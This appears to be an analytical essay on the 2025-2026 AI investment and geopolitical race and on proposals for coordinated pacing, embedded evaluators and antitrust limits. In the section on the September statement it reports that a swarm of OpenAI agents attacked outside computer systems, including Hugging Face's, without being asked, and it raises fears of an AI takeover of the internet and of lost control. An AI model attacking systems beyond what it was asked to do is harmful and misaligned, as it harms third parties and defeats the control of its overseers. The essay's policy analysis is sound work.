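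Meta has given in to investors before. In October 2022 it said it would spend $34–39 billion in 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. By July 2023 it had lowered the plan to $27–30 billion. Zuckerberg controlled the company then, as he does now, so investors could not have forced him to cut. His firmness in 2026 suggests that he thought slowing down had become more dangerous, or that faster revenue growth had made spending easier to justify.

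Investors may gain influence because the companies increasingly need their money. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026. Meta is also planning a new class of stock and hopes to raise $95 billion from it, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) reports that Meta said in a filing that it may need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Oracle has gone furthest in spending more than its operations bring in, with capex of $55.7 billion against $32 billion from operations in the fiscal year to May 2026.

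A company that spends its own cash can ignore a bad week on the stock market, but one that has to sell bonds or shares may find that raising money has become too expensive, regardless of its fears or customer demand. If several companies then cut back together, it will look like herding, although they may only have faced the same lenders. At the end of October they were still planning to spend more, and Amazon expected its capex to rise "significantly" in 2027.

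### Why the figures fit several motives

Spending totals alone cannot show whether companies are reacting to each other. Suppose two companies each raise their budgets by $20 billion. Each may have received $20 billion of extra orders and ignored the other. Or each may have received only $10 billion of extra orders and also added 50 cents for every dollar the other added. Half of the other's $20 billion increase accounts for the remaining $10 billion, so the accounts look identical in both cases. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski named this general difficulty the reflection problem.

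An event that directly affects only one company can distinguish the two cases. If only the second company had received the extra $10 billion of orders, the first would add no spending in the case without reactions. In the case with reactions, the first would add about $6.7 billion and the second about $13.3 billion.

Such events are rare in AI because nearly everything that affects one of these companies affects the others at the same time. They read the same research and sell to many of the same customers. Klein notes that most of the extra money goes to a handful of suppliers: Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and TSMC. When Nvidia ships a new chip or memory prices rise, every company's budget rises within the same few months, and part of the increase may not buy more computing power.

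Economists have found ways around the problem in larger samples. In 2021 Maria Cecilia Bustamante and Laurent Frésard published a study of American companies whose markets only partly overlap. If a company's competitor also operates in a second market, events there can change the competitor's investment without directly affecting the first company. Bustamante and Frésard found that companies invest more when their competitors do. The effect was stronger in concentrated markets and among smaller companies with less precise information, which suggests that some of them were learning from their competitors as well as competing with them.

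Their method would be difficult to apply to the AI race. Four companies over the 15 quarters from the start of 2023 to September 2026 give only 60 observations, and far fewer separate decisions, because a single contract can determine a company's spending for years. The results would also depend on how spending is measured. Microsoft's total capex in the third quarter of 2026 was about 30 per cent higher than a year earlier, but the cash it paid for property and equipment had more than doubled. The two figures differ because total capex also includes leases.

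Even if Amazon clearly responded to Microsoft's budget, it might have done so because it feared losing customers or because it believed Microsoft knew something about future demand. To distinguish these motives, we would need an event that strengthened or weakened Microsoft without revealing anything about the value of AI. The late deliveries of 2026 come close, since Microsoft explained them publicly and they were unrelated to customer demand. But a delay of a few months gives Amazon little reason to spend less, even if Microsoft is the competitor it fears most.

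## The two motives among governments

Governments can race for much the same two reasons as companies. A government is racing out of fear of a rival if it would slow down once a particular country did. Because a state can't go out of business, the closest thing to fear of irrelevance is fear of dependence, the worry that a country's hospitals, factories and armed forces will run on AI that foreigners can price, restrict or switch off. A country can be dependent in this sense even if it uses AI everywhere.

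How much a state loses by coming second in the AI race depends largely on nuclear weapons. If AI let one country disarm another, second place might be worth almost nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who worry that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed runner-up could lose markets and influence but keep its independence.

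### The United States and China

American officials say they want to beat China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended racing to AGI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The next year Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts. When several AI chief executives called in September 2026 for a slowdown, President Trump objected that it would let China catch up. He said the United States was ahead and added, "I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

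Export controls are better evidence of a government's motives than speeches because they cost American companies sales. A government that only wanted a place for its own industry would gain little by holding back another country's. Shortly before the main chip controls of October 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. But the controls also had a narrower military purpose, so they don't show that Washington was racing to build superintelligence.

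The US government has since loosened the controls several times. In December 2025, for example, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had defended earlier sales of weaker chips as a way to keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology, which is also a way of competing with China. But a government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell a rival the chips to build it.

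China's aims look different. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into use, with a target of 90 per cent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Xi Jinping has also stressed applications and self-reliance. China's 2017 national plan did include a goal about rank, which was to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. When Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused him of "fearmongering" and said malicious competition would "serve no one's interests".

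Such denials prove little, since a government that was secretly racing would issue them too. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, which is stronger evidence against a secret race because a state seeking a decisive lead would have reason to stop them. But a competitor that is behind can also gain by giving away models that undercut the leaders. And some Chinese companies talk about superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive presented a plan for reaching it.

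China's chip programme best fits the fear of dependence. In 2024 the government set up a fund of about $47 billion for the domestic chip industry, after the United States had shown it could cut off supplies. The programme would be much less urgent if China could count on buying the best foreign chips, but the United States can't easily assure China of that after withdrawing access once. American export controls meant to protect a lead therefore give China a reason to hurry even if it doesn't expect to come first.

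### What Europe wants from its own computing power

The European Union fears dependence more openly. When it announced a package of technology measures in June 2026, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not risk depending on others for technologies that keep hospitals running and energy grids stable (The National, *Making our own choices*, 2026). At the same launch, the Commission blamed decades of "borrowing more than building" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*).

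By August, von der Leyen was saying that European businesses were adopting AI at a pace similar to their American competitors, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). If so, Europe is keeping up as a user of AI. Its worry is that it will keep buying the technology at a high price from American or Chinese suppliers. The warning in Euronews' *OECD chief* (2026) that Europe "cannot afford to miss" the AI transformation therefore describes only part of the problem.

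A government with this worry might pursue any of three aims, and each has its own remedy.

| Aim | What the government would build | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| To lead | A frontier developer of its own | Getting ahead of the present leaders |
| Bargaining power | Something foreign suppliers need | Suppliers that would suffer from a break too |
| Secure access | Local data centres, with several suppliers of models | Supplies that no foreign government or company can cut off |

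The EU has pursued all of these goals, sometimes through the same data centres. In April 2025 the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* committed the EU to becoming "a global leader" in AI. The plan included "gigafactories", very large data centres financed with public and private money. According to Capacity Media's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*, the Commission meant them to support frontier models with trillions of parameters and initially had up to five sites in mind. It also wanted them open to all users on fair terms, according to heise online's *EU Commission*. That suits a government seeking access more than one trying to build a champion.

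In September 2026 von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. She also called for Europe to "pace the frontier", although a region that feared only being left behind might also want those ahead to slow down.

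The budget also suggests that Europe isn't trying to lead. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). It is offering as much as €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors. The combined €30 billion is roughly $35 billion, about two thirds of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. It could give European researchers and companies useful computing power, but it won't buy Europe a lasting place at the frontier.

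### The envoy's warning

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a blueprint warning that Europe would fall further behind without immediate action. The headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) gives his deadline. Snabe had planned to report in March but released initial recommendations early because AI was advancing so fast, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). This is the behavior that fear of irrelevance should produce, because the technology's progress set the timetable and a pause by either the United States or China alone would not have removed the danger he described.

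Six of Snabe's ten proposals concern industries such as health, transport and robotics. The other four cover AI models, governance, computing power and semiconductors. He still talks about Europe leading, but in using AI in industry, where it is already strong. The blueprint is not binding and the Commission is still collecting comments, so it is better evidence of alarm than of commitment.

Its most revealing goal is for Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2030. The economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others had proposed the same figure in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). Fifteen per cent is close to Europe's share of the world economy, so the aim is to keep a proportionate place.

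A target set as a share of world capacity also ties Europe's spending to everyone else's. A region with 5 per cent of world capacity would have to triple its capacity to reach 15 per cent if the world total stayed the same, but would need twelve times as much if the total quadrupled. The Commission's 2025 goal of tripling data-centre capacity within five to seven years would not raise Europe's share if the rest of the world tripled its capacity too. A government concerned only with access could instead build only as much as its hospitals, companies and armed forces needed.

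A 15 per cent share wouldn't end Europe's dependence either, because data centres in Europe could still run American models on American chips. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the EU had taken digital sovereignty more seriously since 2025 without effectively reducing its dependencies. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, said Europe needs enough technical depth to sustain its advantages in applying AI, but doesn't need to win the scaling race.

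Europe's best source of bargaining power is probably ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the most advanced chips. The stronger European role in semiconductors that Snabe calls for would build on this. But the Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports to China under American pressure, so having ASML doesn't guarantee that Europe can decide how to use that power.

On the whole, Europe's actions fit a search for secure access better than an attempt to lead. If that is right, reliable supplies would reassure Europe more than a setback at OpenAI would, and a plan to share AI's benefits between countries would have to guarantee secure access as well as low prices.

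### South Korea's national models

South Korea has paid for models as well as data centres. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop national models and set them a target of performing at least 95 per cent as well as the leading foreign ones. The target implies that South Korea wanted to keep close to the leaders rather than overtake them.

In January 2026 the ministry dropped the team led by Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine. Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry decided that its model was not independent enough. If the government had wanted only access, it would have had little reason to object, because anyone can download Qwen. It evidently wanted Koreans to know how to build a model without foreign help. That knowledge protects the country if it loses access to foreign models and helps it bargain for better terms. The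 programme may also have been industrial policy, since it gives domestic companies work.

### Whether race talk creates the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that talk of an AI race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk encourages governments to treat AI as something one side wins, which makes it harder to discuss how to develop it safely. It can also start a real race, because a country told that its rival is hurrying has a reason to hurry as well. If somebody wins that race, a small group may end up with too much power.

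In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a lead they called the "missile gap". By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was ahead, but the American build-up continued and the Soviets later built many more of their own.

Later critics have focused on who benefits from talk of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that officials and AI companies in the United States and China use it to resist regulation. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the US-China race began as a fiction and that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since concluded that people associated with the United States "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (quoted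 in Rendall et al.).

Others reply that the rivalry is real whether or not anyone calls it a race. The political scientist Graham Allison considers AI central to what he calls the fiercest rivalry in history between a rising power and an established one. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that the United States and China both have "enormous incentives to keep moving". On this view, even if Americans stopped talking about a race, China would still have capable developers, a large army and a claim to Taiwan.

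Both sides can be right, because two countries can be rivals without racing to superintelligence. The Soviet Union was a real rival to the United States even though the supposed missile gap did not exist. The critics have a good case that Beijing has not shown it is racing to superintelligence, but the chip controls and China's response to them are evidence that the rivalry extends well beyond rhetoric.

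### What the triple risk adds

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: a country could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it builds. Their account of war suggests that even a country that leads the race might not be safe. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge the other's strength, and a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. They doubt that either side would lightly attack a nuclear power, but a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

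The third danger makes winning less valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would make AI safer because the United States could give up part of it to do more safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that his argument assumes that the US government would be willing to do so and that China would neither attack nor refuse the terms.

Even so, a government that accepts the danger may still race. In an invented example, a government rates coming first with AI under control at 100 and losing control at 0. The risk of losing control is 30 per cent if both countries race, 20 per cent if one does and 10 per cent if neither does. The countries are equally likely to come first if they move at the same speed, but one that races alone has a 90 per cent chance. The table shows the government's average result for two views of how good the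 world would be if the rival came first.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's success worth 20: race** | 42 | 73.6 |
| **Rival's success worth 20: hold back** | 22.4 | 54 |
| **Rival's success worth 80: race** | 63 | 78.4 |
| **Rival's success worth 80: hold back** | 65.6 | 81 |

If the government values its rival's success at 20, racing is its best response whatever the rival does, although both countries would do better if they both held back. If it values that success at 80, holding back is its best response whatever the rival does. With these figures, the best response switches at about 73. Race talk can therefore help create a race just by persuading officials that a rival's victory would be a disaster, even if nobody's estimate of the danger from AI changes.

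Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share research on keeping AI under control, even without a treaty, since no country gains if its rival loses control. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is harder with AI because a method that makes a system more controllable may also make it more useful, so a country that shares it could give away part of its lead.

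### When companies invoke China

AI companies often cite China when they ask Washington for something, and their requests tend to suit their business. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that America could lose the race if its developers could not train on copyrighted material. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that restricting chip sales helps China by pushing it to make its own chips. Anthropic, which sells no chips, wants tighter restrictions. Axios noted that Zuckerberg's warning about foreign models came while policymakers were debating how much control to have over powerful models.

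If companies can use the same rival to support opposite policies, invoking that rival is partly a way to persuade officials. Executives may still be sincere, because they may convince themselves first. But in the private messages counted earlier, they named Google far more often than China. Most of those messages date from before 2020, when Chinese developers were further behind, so they are weak evidence of what executives fear now.

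In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The company's willingness to lose that money is some evidence of a real concern, though the policy also made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude and may have pleased officials in Washington.

Recent internal budget papers would be better evidence of a company's motive. If fear of China drives its spending, its managers would probably discuss Chinese models when they decide how much computing power to buy. The company would probably also be ready to slow down if a reliable agreement bound Chinese developers, even if its American competitors carried on. If it instead cited OpenAI or Google as its reason to continue, that would show that fear of China was not its main motive.

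## Agreements between rivals to slow down

If two developers race because each fears the other, both may gain by agreeing to slow down. They would need a limit they can measure, a way to check that the other side is keeping to it, a response to cheating, and legal permission. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down together, and their attempt is a partial test of why companies race. An agreement among the leaders would probably do much to slow the race if companies mainly fear one another, but if they mainly fear irrelevance, those that are behind would probably refuse to join because a slower race could keep them behind for longer.

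### What the companies would limit

An agreement could limit the computing power used in training, the capabilities of the finished models, or how soon a developer may move from one step to the next. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Capability is closer to what people worry about. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a METR finding that the length of software task AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, which means it grows eightfold in a year. If developers agreed to a doubling every eight months, it would grow a little under threefold. However, a developer could get around such a limit by delaying the tests.

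A waiting period is easier to check, because an inspector only has to know when a model finished training and what the company has used it for since. But nobody can predict very well how much a wait will slow progress, because that depends on how much the new model would have helped.

If one company cheats, the simplest response is for the others to speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that threat can be enough to deter cheating, provided the others would discover it quickly. Real companies would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a breach and who decides, since two honest developers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

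### Promises that depend on a rival

A developer that fears its rivals can promise to slow down if they do too. The Anthropic Institute made such an offer in a 2026 essay on AI systems that design their own successors. As Felstead recounts, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

A company that promises to stop only if its rivals do loses nothing until they act, so the promise is weak evidence of how much the company would give up. The condition is also hard to meet, because Anthropic wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together. If each developer has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining and passing inspection, the chance that all of them do so is 59 per cent for five developers and 35 per cent for ten.

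In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Some developers also doubted that a pause would be useful. Amodei has since written that it made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

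OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a trustworthy project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. The charter suggests, as a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would end a race without both sides having to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI, but OpenAI would have to accept that a rival is both ahead and trustworthy.

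The promise probably has little practical force in 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked it, even when some observers ranked Anthropic first, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce it. Keeping it might also be illegal. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and a contract for one of the two leading developers to stop competing with the other is close to what competition law exists to prevent.

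### Seeing inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed a way to check on rivals' unreleased models, similar to the one Fudenberg and Koh suggest. He asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. An evaluator can also tell a rival that a company is complying without revealing how its models work.

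Amodei compared these embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic, and a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave.

Karpf's objection matters less for an agreement between rivals than for safety in general. If evaluators report that one company has broken the limit, its competitor has a strong reason to respond by speeding up. But if evaluators at both companies report dangerous training methods and both companies would rather carry on, neither has a reason to punish the other, so only a government or the public could make them stop.

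Companies can also publish measurements of their internal progress. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss in November and that Amodei credited it as a yardstick for capability. Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured it on its own code, so another company's figures would not be directly comparable. A limit based on this measure would need a shared set of text that no developer had trained on, and it would miss whatever a model learned in later stages of training.

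### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and Felstead explains that a joint pause has the same form, because competitors would promise one another not to develop or release products.

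Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault" on the policy behind the law. Congress had decided that competition gives better results, so the engineers could not justify the ban by claiming that competition was dangerous.

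AI developers would have to make an uncomfortably similar argument. They could add that an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them, and Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

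The companies' risk depends on how they are connected. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme with a pause required by law.

| Form of pause | What connects the companies | Antitrust risk |
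|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor's power to trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test stops another's work |
| The companies promise one another to pause | A formal agreement | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Congress orders developers to stop at a threshold | The same law applies to all | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

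Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

Even a public offer can cause legal trouble. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, told investors the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only competitor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. An offer to pause AI development for safety's sake is very different from one about coupon prices, and companies have strong legal protection when they ask the government for regulation. But a cautious lawyer would still read Anthropic's conditional offer closely before publication.

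Regulators could reduce the uncertainty without changing the law. A comment from the Mercatus Center notes that the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and asked in February 2026 whether to replace them. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the company's plan. Such a letter would not stop private parties or states from suing.

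Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI companies but saw value in guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if officials could excuse a loss of competition for safety's sake, they would soon excuse it for whatever social or economic goal was in fashion.

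Much useful cooperation may need no special treatment under antitrust law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A proposal in Lawfare would create a safe harbour for safety collaboration, perhaps modelled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. This would help laboratories that want to exchange test results. It would help less with an agreement to slow down, which laboratories need because each fears that a rival will pull ahead if it slows down alone.

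### From the July statement to the White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's control. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

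The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so senior people at several companies shared the worry. The pressure they described could come from either fear, because they did not say whose competition they meant. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the laboratory Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

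Amodei went further on 12 September and called for companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

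Besides the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to accept at once, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would need the government's help for legal reasons. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outsiders confirm it, but he did not want them to halt training.

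Axios reported the next day that Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed the proposal within hours. Parekh also names Nadella. Three days after the essay appeared, Altman conceded that people had reason to worry that competitive pressure would stop companies from putting safety first, according to 凤凰网's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

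The response in Washington was mixed. Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Trump himself objected that a slowdown would help China.

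Even so, the administration took up parts of the plan. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published in the autumn, "advocated" industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. That word suggests a recommendation, not a requirement with penalties. The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Both measures help governments or rivals find out what is happening, but neither limits the speed of development.

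In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and impose a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Developers would also have to stop training or deploying models that passed set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. According to Parekh, the risk assessments would be due whenever a company began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the testers could block training as well as releases.

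This shift from a pact to a law deals with the antitrust problem. It also means that, eleven weeks after the endorsements, Amodei was still looking to Congress for a limit that would bind his rivals.

### Who agreed and who held out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are one another's closest competitors, and the heads of all three wanted to slow down together. That fits fear of rivals, since a joint limit would ease each company's worry that the other two would pull ahead. But endorsing an essay required little of them, and none had to accept a specific numerical limit.

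Meta was the clearest holdout. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and could act on its own. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to work on safety, adding, "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would." Later that month he rejected "industrywide coordination" outright, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

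Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, supported letting independent evaluators examine its models but was unwilling to join other companies in an agreement to slow down. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that is behind and fears staying there, and Barmann (2026) reads his position this way in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*. Zuckerberg's own explanation was that lawsuits and customers already push companies to be careful, because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions. He may believe this, but the argument is better for everyday faults than for rare disasters, whose victims may never have been customers and whose damages could exceed anything a company could pay.

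SpaceX and Microsoft fit the prediction less well. Their own models are behind the leaders', yet Musk and Nadella supported pacing. Both companies, though, have a place in the industry that doesn't depend on those models. SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic, and Microsoft owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells computing power to both. How secure a company's place is may therefore predict its attitude to pacing better than how far its models are behind. But Musk also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded xAI the same year, so his support for pacing is weak evidence of what he will do.

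Nvidia's place in AI is as secure as any company's, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed slowing down. CBS News reported that he wanted AI developed "as fast as we can" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). Weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). His position can be explained without either fear, because Nvidia sells chips to nearly every participant in the race and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and competes with Microsoft to host other companies' models, does not appear in Parekh's list of early supporters.

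The responses of half a dozen companies aren't enough to show which motive is stronger, but they suggest that the three leaders could reach a pact more easily than the whole industry could. Anthropic has made clear that it wants a pact covering the whole industry.

### How much room the American lead leaves

Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He thought the Chinese projects would neglect the danger of losing control of AI, and that if they kept control anyway, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

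In November he wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to Parekh. If the lead is nine months and American developers halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, China catches up after 18 months. The Americans will have made nine months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain nine months for safety work. At 80 per cent of full speed, the lead lasts 45 months, but the gain is still nine months.

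This is a problem for Amodei's plan. He hoped slowing down would provide "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. By his own figures, American companies acting alone could gain a year at most. For a longer delay, either China would have to slow down too or the United States would have to increase its lead. This helps explain why Amodei combines pacing with tighter controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

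The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers would advance at the same speed even if the Americans slowed down. If they progress partly by copying American models, they would slow down too, and the American lead would last longer.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that months are the wrong measure of the American lead over China. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and as AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly takes the place of researchers. On this view, pacing might slow the United States little, if at all, overall. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies split American computing power equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a pooled Chinese project.

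Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues in *The Race to What?* (2026) that a country can lead in models, robots, factories or cyber defence, and that Amodei does not explain how a small lead in models would turn into military domination. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming, whenever he discusses China, that AI will stay obedient. That seems unfair, since Amodei mentions the danger that Chinese projects will lose control of their AI. But Bauschard is right that the permissible slowdown depends on a lead that nobody has defined. An executive who wanted to avoid slowing down could choose a measure on which China was close behind.

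### Whether the leaders want to freeze the race

As Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning when it called for a slowdown. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company would want that assurance whether it feared its rivals or wanted to protect its lead.

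Whether a limit freezes the ranking depends on its form. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower scores 80. If a growth limit lets both improve by 10 per cent a year, they reach 110 and 88 after one year, and the follower never catches up. If a ceiling instead keeps both below 105 until safety improves, the follower can catch up. Amodei's proposed rules are closer to a ceiling than to a growth limit, because they apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company in Meta's position could catch up before the waiting period affected it much, though it would then struggle to overtake anybody.

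The suspicion of a cartel is harder to answer. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to "form a cartel". Their suspicion makes economic sense even if Amodei is sincere, because the companies could profit from a slowdown that did nothing for safety. If all the leading developers agreed to halve their spending on research and future models, Anthropic would save almost $5 billion every six months at its early 2026 rate, and its customers would have no better model to switch to.

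However, the outsiders who threaten a safety agreement would also threaten a cartel. If the leaders held back their models and raised prices, developers of open-weight models would take some of their customers. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that such a group could form, partly because Zuckerberg does not want to join. (OPEC is the organisation through which oil-exporting countries limit production.) Regulators could also set conditions that a real safety agreement could meet but a cartel could not. They could permit limits on training and internal use, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, publish the terms and set an end date for the permission.

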